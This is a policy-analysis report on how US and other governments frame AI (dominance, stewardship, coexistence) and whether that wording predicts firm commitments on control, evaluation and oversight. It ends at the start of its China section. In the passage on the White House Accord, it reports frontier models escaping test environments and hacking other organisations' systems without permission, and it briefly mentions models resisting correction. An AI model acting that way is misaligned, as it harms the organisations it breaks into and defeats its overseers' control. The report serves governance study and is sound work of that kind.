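# Supremacy, stewardship and coexistence: how governments describe the relationship between humans and AI, and whether the wording predicts what they do

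## The three framings and how to test whether they matter

Governments describe the relationship they want between people and artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in national strategies, executive orders, statutes and international declarations. Some write about winning a race or keeping humans in charge of machines, which this report calls supremacy. Others write about responsible care (stewardship), and a few about living and working alongside AI (coexistence). The same governments have also made, or avoided making, commitments on who can stop an AI system, who tests it and who can penalise its developer. These commitments may not match the wording, and where they do, something else may explain both.

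The three names are categories for sorting texts. Governments do not apply them to themselves, and a single document often mixes two or more of the framings.

### Four kinds of text and the force of each

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for AI, typically for the next several years, and where money and effort should go. It can steer research funding, public purchasing and the work of ministries, but it is not law, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. Some strategies are more exacting than others. In the American plan of July 2025, which an online archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House named a lead agency for many of its recommended actions, so critics know whom to ask about progress on those actions.

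An executive order is a written instruction from the President of the United States, usually to federal agencies. It can have the force of law only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for members of Congress. A later President can generally revoke it. For example, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it after taking office in 2025.

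A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind companies and citizens as well as officials, and it can create a regulator with the power to fine. It lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An order that Trump issued in September 2026 shows how an order differs from a statute. It told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged and gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider. The existing definition is in a statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which a President cannot rewrite by order.

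An international declaration is a joint statement by several governments. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to create binding obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Whether a declaration is binding depends on the parties' intention rather than the title, and that intention can be hard to establish. Britain and China meant their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty, so it bound them. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding at first, but some of its provisions may have since become binding as customary law. A declaration without legal force may still carry political or moral force, as the Department of Justice Canada notes in its definition.

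### Framing, and the framings of AI

Framing is the choice of words that presents an issue as one kind of problem with one kind of remedy. This version of the idea comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who argued in *Framing* (1993) that a writer frames an issue by picking out certain parts of it and giving them extra prominence, so that readers are more likely to notice and remember them. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Stories that used it presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A frame in a particular text need not do all four of these things, and many sentences do none.

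The best-known evidence that framing affects choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. The certain result was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as 200 people saved, but by 22 percent when the same result was described as 400 people dying.

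Two of Entman's cautions apply to government documents. First, a frame that a researcher finds in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own ideas. Second, counting favourable and unfavourable words is a poor way to find the frame, because it gives a phrase in an annex the same weight as one in the title. It is better to identify which problem and which remedy the text makes most prominent.

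"Supremacy" covers two framings. In a national dominance framing, AI is a means for one country to surpass others. The American government's page *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* places the United States in a "race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence", and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the aim of the 2025 plan as "global AI supremacy". In a human primacy framing, humans must stay above AI and keep the final say. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, used this framing on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the wording as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

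These two senses can diverge. A country might overtake every rival with systems that nobody can reliably stop, or keep its systems under firm control and fall behind. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Trump told delegates that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hours later Burnham asked the same assembly for a single set of global principles for the most advanced AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. But human control can also be a means to national advantage. The 2025 American plan includes a research programme on controlling AI systems, on the grounds that the armed forces and security agencies cannot make full use of systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

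In a stewardship framing, humans or institutions are responsible for guiding AI on behalf of the public or future people. The standard source is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The Recommendation's first section lists principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". It is also a good example of mixed framings, because a 2024 revision added a human primacy idea to that section: people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm.

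A coexistence framing presents AI systems or robots as partners or participants in society, with which people live and work. It is the least settled of the categories. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) reviews the OECD principles, the European Union's AI Act and similar documents, and concludes that they do not by themselves provide a theory of coexistence. A phrase such as "human–AI partnership" may therefore mean anything from a legal status for robots to a helpful tool at work, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

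Entman's four jobs help tell the framings apart. The entries below are typical forms, and a real document may fill only one or two columns.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National dominance | A rival country gets ahead | Slow construction, burdensome rules | Our lead is good for the nation and its allies | Build faster, cut rules, guard technology |
| Human primacy | People lose the final say | Systems act or improve themselves without direction | Machines must not rule people | Keep the power to intervene and stop |
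| Stewardship | AI harms people or leaves them out | Careless development or use | Those in charge owe a duty to others | Principles, risk management, accountability |
| Coexistence | People and machines fit together badly | Mistrust, poor design, unprepared institutions | AI can be a good partner | Design, education, shared rules of conduct |

Other scholars categorize government framings of AI differently. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), for instance, uses "economic opportunity" and "technological sovereignty". Using different categories could change whether wording appears to predict what governments do.

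### How wording could shape commitments

One way a frame can affect policy is by shaping the agenda. A frame that selects some problems leaves out others, and officials rarely draft remedies for a problem that nobody has named. Entman describes the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which political leaders argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside that frame, so it got little publicity and gained few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Similarly, a government that defines the AI problem as losing to a rival may never ask who can switch a system off. National strategies make some risks more visible than others, according to the review *Who Can Change Course?* (2026).

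Wording may also decide which ministry leads. A competitiveness problem naturally goes to a commerce department and a security problem to an intelligence service, and each has its own habits. Trump's order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) ties cybersecurity to "our global AI dominance". Under that order the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, evaluates new models against a secret benchmark to decide which of them count as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the arrangement as voluntary for companies. This suggests a link but does not show that dominance wording put the agency in charge. The 2025 plan also aimed at dominance, yet under it a centre in the Department of Commerce got much of the evaluation work. The 2026 order put more emphasis on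 cybersecurity, and the agency's existing expertise may explain its role better than the wording does.

Opponents and allies can also quote a leader's public promise back to them. At a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne reminded Burnham that he had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and asked what he would do about systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham had come with an announcement ready, so it is hard to say how far the reminder influenced him, but Byrne could put the question that way only because Burnham had made the promise.

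### Why it might not

The simplest objection is that the wording is cheap talk, a term from game theory for a message that someone can send without losing anything or committing to anything. A government that plans strict rules can promise ethical AI as easily as one that plans none, so the promise tells a reader little about what the government will do. Of the 74 national strategies examined in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), 68 support ethical use. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing, or when critics can embarrass a speaker who breaks a promise.

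Symbolic policy goes further than talk: a government takes a visible official action that signals concern or mastery but doesn't change what the regulated parties do. Trump's order renaming AI may be an example. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he signed it to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The order requires federal agencies to use the new name in their letters, websites and reports, but the change of name gives nobody a new power to test or stop an AI system. An instrument can therefore have legal force without containing any commitment on safety. The name could still matter. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, notes that a frame is especially powerful once a common term carries it, because anyone who uses another word risks sounding uninformed. If the new name does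 affect how Americans think about AI, the effect will probably be slow and difficult to trace.

The third difficulty is that officials write for several audiences at once. Burnham's statement of 30 November contains a call to other nations, a request to AI companies, reassurance for voters after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a promise of growth and better health care. A researcher who picks out the line for foreign governments will classify the document differently from one who picks out the line for investors, and neither line necessarily reveals what ministers intend to do. *Who Can Change Course?* argues that ethical vocabulary can influence practice, but that its presence in a strategy is not evidence that the people affected have any say.

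### Control, evaluation, oversight, and a scale from 0 to 4

To compare wording with conduct, one needs a measure of conduct. Three kinds of commitment bear most directly on advanced AI.

A control commitment is a promise that people can direct, correct or stop an AI system. An evaluation commitment is a promise to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. An oversight commitment is a promise that someone other than the developer can inspect, demand information or impose penalties. Each can exist without the others. A company that tests its own model and keeps the results to itself provides evaluation without oversight, and a regulator that can demand documents about a system no one knows how to shut down has oversight without control.

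Each kind of commitment receives a score for how firm it is. The examples all concern evaluation.

| Score | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wording only | A minister declares that AI must be safe |
| 1 | Voluntary undertaking | Companies agree to let a public body test their models |
| 2 | Funded public body or dated official process | The government funds a testing institute, or sets a date for testing rules |
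| 3 | Binding duty in law | A statute obliges developers to test from a date two years away |
| 4 | Binding duty in force with a body that can penalise | The duty applies now and a regulator can fine those who skip it |

An invented example is the passage "AI must remain under human control; developers are invited to share test results." It presents the loss of human control as the main problem and keeping that control as the remedy. It mentions no rival country, no duty of care towards the public and no partnership with machines, so the framing is human primacy.

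Control scores 0 because the sentence containing "must", though it sounds like a command, does not tell anyone in particular to do anything and provides no mechanism for stopping a system. Evaluation scores 1 because the passage asks developers to share test results but leaves the choice to them, which makes it voluntary. A strict coder could object that an invitation becomes an undertaking only when somebody accepts it, and would give 0 until then. The scale needs a rule for this case, and the score of 1 follows the more generous rule, which gives credit for a specific request to a specific party. Oversight scores 0 because nobody can insist on seeing the results or punish a developer for declining the invitation.

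The passage got its only point for its politest word and none for "must", its strongest. Evaluation and oversight would both rise to 4 if the passage were redrafted slightly, as a statute in force that required developers to test their models and give the results to a regulator within 30 days. The regulator would also need the power to fine those who did not. Control would stay at 0, because reporting test results does not stop a machine.

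Real texts, such as Burnham's statement, are harder to score. The sentence about always retaining control scores 0 by itself. His offer of independent evaluation is voluntary for companies, which would score 1, but the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, would do the work with public money, so evaluation scores 2. The toughest item on the page, a bill with larger fines, concerns the cyber security of essential services and data centres. It creates no duty to test or control a frontier model, so it adds nothing to any of the three scores.

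Like the framings, the scale is an analytic tool with limits. Its numbers only rank commitments, so a 4 is firmer than a 2 but not twice as firm, and an average of the three scores would mean very little. The scale also measures firmness, not effect. A skilled institute at level 2 may expose more dangerous behaviour than a level 3 duty that companies meet by filling in a form. The scores have to cover everything a government has done by a given date, including its laws and budgets. A strategy cannot impose a legal duty, so scoring strategies alone would make commitments look weak everywhere because of the type of document.

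### What "predicts" would require

Suppose that eight countries have published strategies. Four use a stewardship framing, score 3 for oversight and host no frontier developers (the companies that build frontier models). The other four use a national dominance framing, score 1 and all host frontier developers. The wording matches the scores perfectly, but it adds nothing to a forecast based on where the developers are, which already predicts all eight scores.

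For a framing to predict commitments, then, it must tell us something beyond what three more ordinary facts already tell us. In symbols, let C be a country's commitment score, F its framing, H whether it hosts frontier developers, L its legal tradition and I its recent incidents. The framing predicts the commitment if

P(C | F, H, L, I) ≠ P(C | H, L, I),

that is, if learning the framing changes the forecast of someone who already knows the other three.

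Each of the three rival explanations is serious. A government with frontier developers at home could lose revenue and military advantage under strict rules, and may talk about winning for the same reason. American and Chinese companies lead the field, and Hits Radio describes the White House as wary of any measure that could make American firms lose ground to Asian competitors. Hosting developers can also make strict rules easier to enforce, because a government can inspect a company on its own soil far more easily than one abroad. Legal tradition matters because some governments respond to a new problem with a detailed statute, while others prefer guidance and leave enforcement to existing regulators and courts. Two countries with the same worry and the same wording could therefore end up at 4 and at 1. Recent incidents can change wording and commitments together. After the attack on the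 Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and in the same statement spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" in AI development. Alarm at the attack could explain both the orders and the wording, without either having caused the other.

The wording must also come before the policy to count as a prediction of it. A text that praises human control while announcing a new regulator describes a decision already taken. Even wording that comes first may not cause the policy. A cabinet that has privately decided to regulate may start talking about control a year before the bill appears, and the talk would then reliably predict the bill without having caused it.

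Three comparisons are possible. The most obvious is between countries, but countries differ in many ways at once. The leading AI companies are concentrated in two countries, so hardly any cases can separate the effect of a government's wording from the effect of hosting those companies. One such case would be a leading host whose government writes mainly about stewardship. Translation adds some doubt, since a Chinese or Japanese phrase may suggest one framing in the original and another in English.

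Following one country over time removes part of this difficulty, because its legal tradition stays the same and its companies usually do too. But wording seldom changes alone. The President who revoked Order 14110 also brought new advisers and a different view of regulation, and any later change in commitments could be due to those. A government may also harden both its language and its rules because the models have become more capable. The most informative cases would be those where the wording changed and little else did. The American renaming comes close. The 2025 plan, as quoted by Asia Times, opened with a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the government's site later carried nearly the same sentence with "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". But the framing stayed the same, so the case can test only the effect of a name.

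Comparing many documents gives a larger sample than studying single countries, and with enough documents a statistical model could control for hosting and legal tradition. But governments copy one another's vocabulary, and a phrase that appears in every strategy cannot explain why commitments differ. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found this pattern in Africa, where every strategy contained development wording but attention to safety was uneven. Researchers with large samples may also be tempted to go back to counting words, the method Entman warned against, and they have little time to check whether a funded institute opened or a regulator issued a fine.

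## The United States: national dominance and "super intelligence"

The American government changed its wording sharply in January 2025, from stewardship to national dominance. The change is a useful test of whether wording matters because the country's leading AI companies and legal system stayed the same. The test is imperfect because the President, his advisers and the models also changed.

### From "safe, secure and trustworthy" to dominance

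The title of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), lists qualities that AI should have and mentions no rival. The order's firmest provision rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a President demand information from industry. Companies training the very largest models had to report their plans and the results of any safety tests to the Department of Commerce, but they did not have to run tests. This is a 3 for oversight on the commitment scale.

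Testing depended on the companies' consent. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. The United States scores 2 for evaluation because it has a funded public body that tests models by agreement with their developers.

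Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed order 14179 (reprinted by CustomsMobile in its notes to the federal AI statute), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The Commerce Department kept the testing body but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The center continued to work with the companies.

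The advisers' plan appeared in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sums it up as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. That is a fair summary of the plan's main aim, but it omits the parts on safety research and testing. In the plan, the White House conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme would cover interpretability (working out how a model's internal processes produce its behaviour), control of AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attempts to make them fail. The plan also assigned the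 Commerce centre to test frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

So the new wording did not end government testing. It seems to have had more effect on the reasons given for safety work, which were largely military, and on some of the testing targets. The plan called for the Commerce centre to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, a task that a stewardship document would probably not have given much priority. But Trump kept the basic arrangement he had inherited, in which a public body tests models with the developers' consent, and it still scored 2.

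Binding rules fared worse under a further order that Trump signed in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He justified it by the promise of "dominance across many domains", accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Three months earlier, California had passed a law that obliges frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The scores below cover only the federal government, so they understate the duties that American developers face. But they also omit this order's attempt to remove commitments that other American governments had made.

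### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

The next change in federal policy followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in the world's software. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Attackers with the same ability could use such flaws to break into computer systems. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them. The administration then planned a new order on AI and cybersecurity, even though it was fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract.

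The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, and several companies intended to send executives. Trump called it off because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony.

It is unclear how much the text changed in those twelve days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the requested period of access to advanced models before release fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the signed order. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump had rejected the day before, he may have gained little more than a shorter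 access period, or nothing of substance.

Most of order 14409 is about defending computer networks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military and civilian systems, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

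A participating developer can ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it will count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using the benchmark and after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that, for example, an electricity company can repair its systems before attackers get the same model. Under the order, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be weeks or months before public release. News reports usually describe the period as ending at public release, so officials could have longer to prepare than the reports imply.

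The order contains no procedure for a model that does badly on the benchmark. Officials can warn the developer and prepare their own defences, but section 3 gives them no power to delay a release. Under its last clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create a licence by statute, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

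The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. The order itself does not define "covered frontier model", and outsiders cannot easily judge where the threshold lies because the benchmark is secret. The order also provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

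The benchmark covers only cyberattack. A model that could help to make a biological weapon, or one that resisted correction, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The White House stressed the order's limits, announcing on social media, as O'Brien reports, that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called it a step in the right direction but feared that giving the National Security Agency's director so much discretion would let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

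Later events gave Londoño's worry some substance. The Congressional Research Service notes that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In the same period, the government was describing its review scheme as voluntary. This makes "voluntary" harder to interpret, since a company that has seen a competitor forced to suspend a model may not feel free to refuse a review. A single intervention is still not a control commitment, because developers and the public cannot tell from it when the government will step in or on what grounds.

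Trump made a more explicit commitment to human control three days after the order, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. He instructed the national security agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". As in the 2025 plan, the reasoning is that AI must be under human control to be useful to the military. The instruction applies only to systems that those agencies use, not to models that companies sell to everyone else.

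### The strong president and the new name

Trump's language became more personal in September 2026. On 14 September, responding to calls for oversight, he wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) quotes the remark as evidence that he sees legislators and regulators as inadequate. The remark keeps a human above AI, as human primacy does, but that human is a single office-holder. Taken alone, it scores 0 for control because he doesn't say what the president would do or when, though the suspension of Anthropic's model suggests that the remark had some substance.

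Eight days later, he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which quotes The Hill. The policy was not new, since the United States had already declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in 2025. Trump also used the speech to introduce his new name for AI, "super intelligence". He argued that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and added that "we have to be careful", as Tangermann (2026) records in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put the American position to the Security Council in more conventional terms. He argued against new international structures that could constrain innovation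 but also pointed to American work on testing models, so the administration was rejecting international control without rejecting evaluation.

Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 voted and 65 percent preferred "super", Stanciuc reports. The order cites no other consultation. Trump signed it as order 14434 on 29 September. The change applies only to future documents. The law firm Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, and that federal vocabulary may now differ from the terms used in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

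Steven Cash, a former CIA officer who runs The Steady State, an association of former national security officials, has made the most ambitious argument that the name matters. He says that "artificial intelligence" describes something people made, which human institutions may therefore govern, whereas "superior intelligence" places people on the lower level of a hierarchy. Once they accept that hierarchy, the political question becomes how an inferior should behave towards a superior. Turning to the remark about the strong president, he suggests that Trump may imagine himself between the two levels, like the senior lord who alone may approach a king, or a pontiff between God and the faithful. The comparisons are figurative, and his claim is that political language often changes before political arrangements do.

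One problem with Cash's argument is that it depends heavily on the word "superior", the option that lost the vote. "Super" can just mean very good, and Trump explained the change by saying the old name undersold the technology. A more serious problem is that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces that definition, which begins with a machine-based system that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Super intelligence is therefore still legally defined as a system that works toward objectives set by people.

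Cash could reply that his subject is how people come to think, which a definition in title 15 of the federal code will hardly affect. He could also point out that AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field, as Jason Blazakis explains in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). To anyone who knows that meaning, the new name does place humans below the technology, whatever Trump intended.

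The renaming also deprives people who want rules for the most powerful AI systems of a word that singled those systems out. On 23 September, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A statute can define its own terms, so the renaming would not stop such a ban from working, but in the government's new vocabulary it would sound like a ban on spam filters and chatbots. There is no good evidence that Trump intended this.

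Whether the change will reach the law depends on the draft legislation that the order required from Kratsios. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the draft had to address a federal definition of super intelligence, possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action. The 60-day deadline was 28 November, but no draft was publicly known by early December. On the day of the deadline, Trump complained that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial" and announced that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory. EconoTimes' *Trump Presses ‘Super Intelligence’ Term After Fox Host Uses ‘AI’* (2026) notes that the September order applies to federal communications and not to private news organizations. Cash's argument will be much stronger if the draft drops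 "human-defined objectives" from the definition, but the renaming will look more like branding if the phrase stays.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also put his name to a short agreement with the heads of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a run of alarming incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

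1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
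4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies organize financial controls in much the same way, with managers, internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. This structure is sensible for catching mistakes that a company wants to catch, but it is weaker when the company knows of a danger and wants to release the model anyway, because every report goes to the company's own board. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and an independent committee would have made those warnings harder to ignore, but neither would have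 obliged OpenAI to tell the government.

The Accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump described it as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing the development of frontier models, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

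Administration officials think the Accord has more force than it appears to. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, and others believe outside audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. Presumably, a company that assures investors its controls are sound when its auditor has reported otherwise could face a fraud case. This is a real incentive, particularly for a company like Anthropic that is preparing to sell shares to the public. But securities law protects investors from deception, so a company that released a dangerous model and was honest with its shareholders about the danger would not obviously break it. Anthropic has already warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

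Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October to carry the Accord forward. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the committee of senior officials, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Kupor is a co-chair. The Force has 120 days to do its work, so its recommendations should reach Trump in early 2027.

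Its members disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department runs those reviews and has already used them on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. But they all use the language of dominance, and Kupor insisted that there is "no daylight" between the President and anyone else on the need to win. Since officials who want more oversight and officials who want less use the same language, it is a poor guide to which of them will prevail.

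*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which supervises a body of this kind for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the body can fine or expel them. An AI version would add little if companies could leave at will. One with compulsory membership and similar powers would be much firmer than the Accord, but it would probably need a statute.

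### Scores, and what the wording explains

Set side by side, the main texts look like this. Each score is for the firmest commitment in that text.

| Text | Prominent wording | Firmest commitment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, 2023 | Safe, secure, trustworthy | Developers of the largest models must report plans and test results | Oversight 3 |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Race, dominance | A Commerce centre tests models with developers' consent | Evaluation 2 |
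| Order 14409, June 2026 | Leadership, dominance, security | Secret benchmark; voluntary access for up to 30 days | Evaluation 2 |
| Order 14434, September 2026 | Super intelligence | None | 0 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Super intelligence, controls and audits | Four layers of control inside companies | 1 for control, evaluation and oversight |

As of December 2026 the federal government therefore scores 1 for control, 2 for evaluation and 1 for oversight. The control score is based on the companies' promise to monitor their models and keep them from hacking. The June memorandum could justify a 2 for the systems that national security agencies use, but not for frontier models in general. DARPA's research does not raise the score, because studying how to control a system is not a commitment to control it. The evaluation score is based on the Commerce centre and the National Security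 Agency's benchmark. The Super Intelligence Force does not qualify as a dated official process for oversight, because its task is to advise on policy and it may well recommend no outside inspection. Bills in Congress would go further. One that the Congressional Research Service mentions, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

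When the wording changed in 2025, oversight fell from 3 to 1, as one would expect if dominance language discourages binding rules. But evaluation stayed at 2 throughout. The fall in oversight is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same President changed the wording and, on taking office, removed the duty. He had probably decided on both before he wrote any policy.

The language of dominance was in place from January 2025 and changed little, so it cannot explain why the government did more about frontier models in the summer and autumn of 2026 than in the previous year. Incidents can explain it, since the June order followed Mythos and the Accord followed the escapes from test environments. The wording may still have limited the response. The best evidence is the cancelled ceremony in May, when Trump stopped an order his own staff had prepared and gave the American lead as his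 reason. Pressure from the companies does not obviously account for his decision, because several had planned to attend and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order he eventually signed. However, any president whose country hosts the leading developers has a lead to protect, which could explain both the language and the decision.

Officials also have a reason for preferring voluntary arrangements that does not depend on dominance. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to write rules around a fixed state of knowledge, because the technology would soon make them obsolete or harmful. Burnham's offer to test frontier models is also voluntary for companies, although it is made in the language of human control.

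## China: people-centred AI, state control and human–machine cooperation

Chinese leaders and Communist Party journals use all three framings, often in the same text. China also has more binding rules on AI than the US federal government, although both countries host frontier developers. The rules only partly match the wording, because most of them govern what AI services tell the public, while the strongest recent wording is about machines escaping human control.

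### World leadership, human control and a helpful partner

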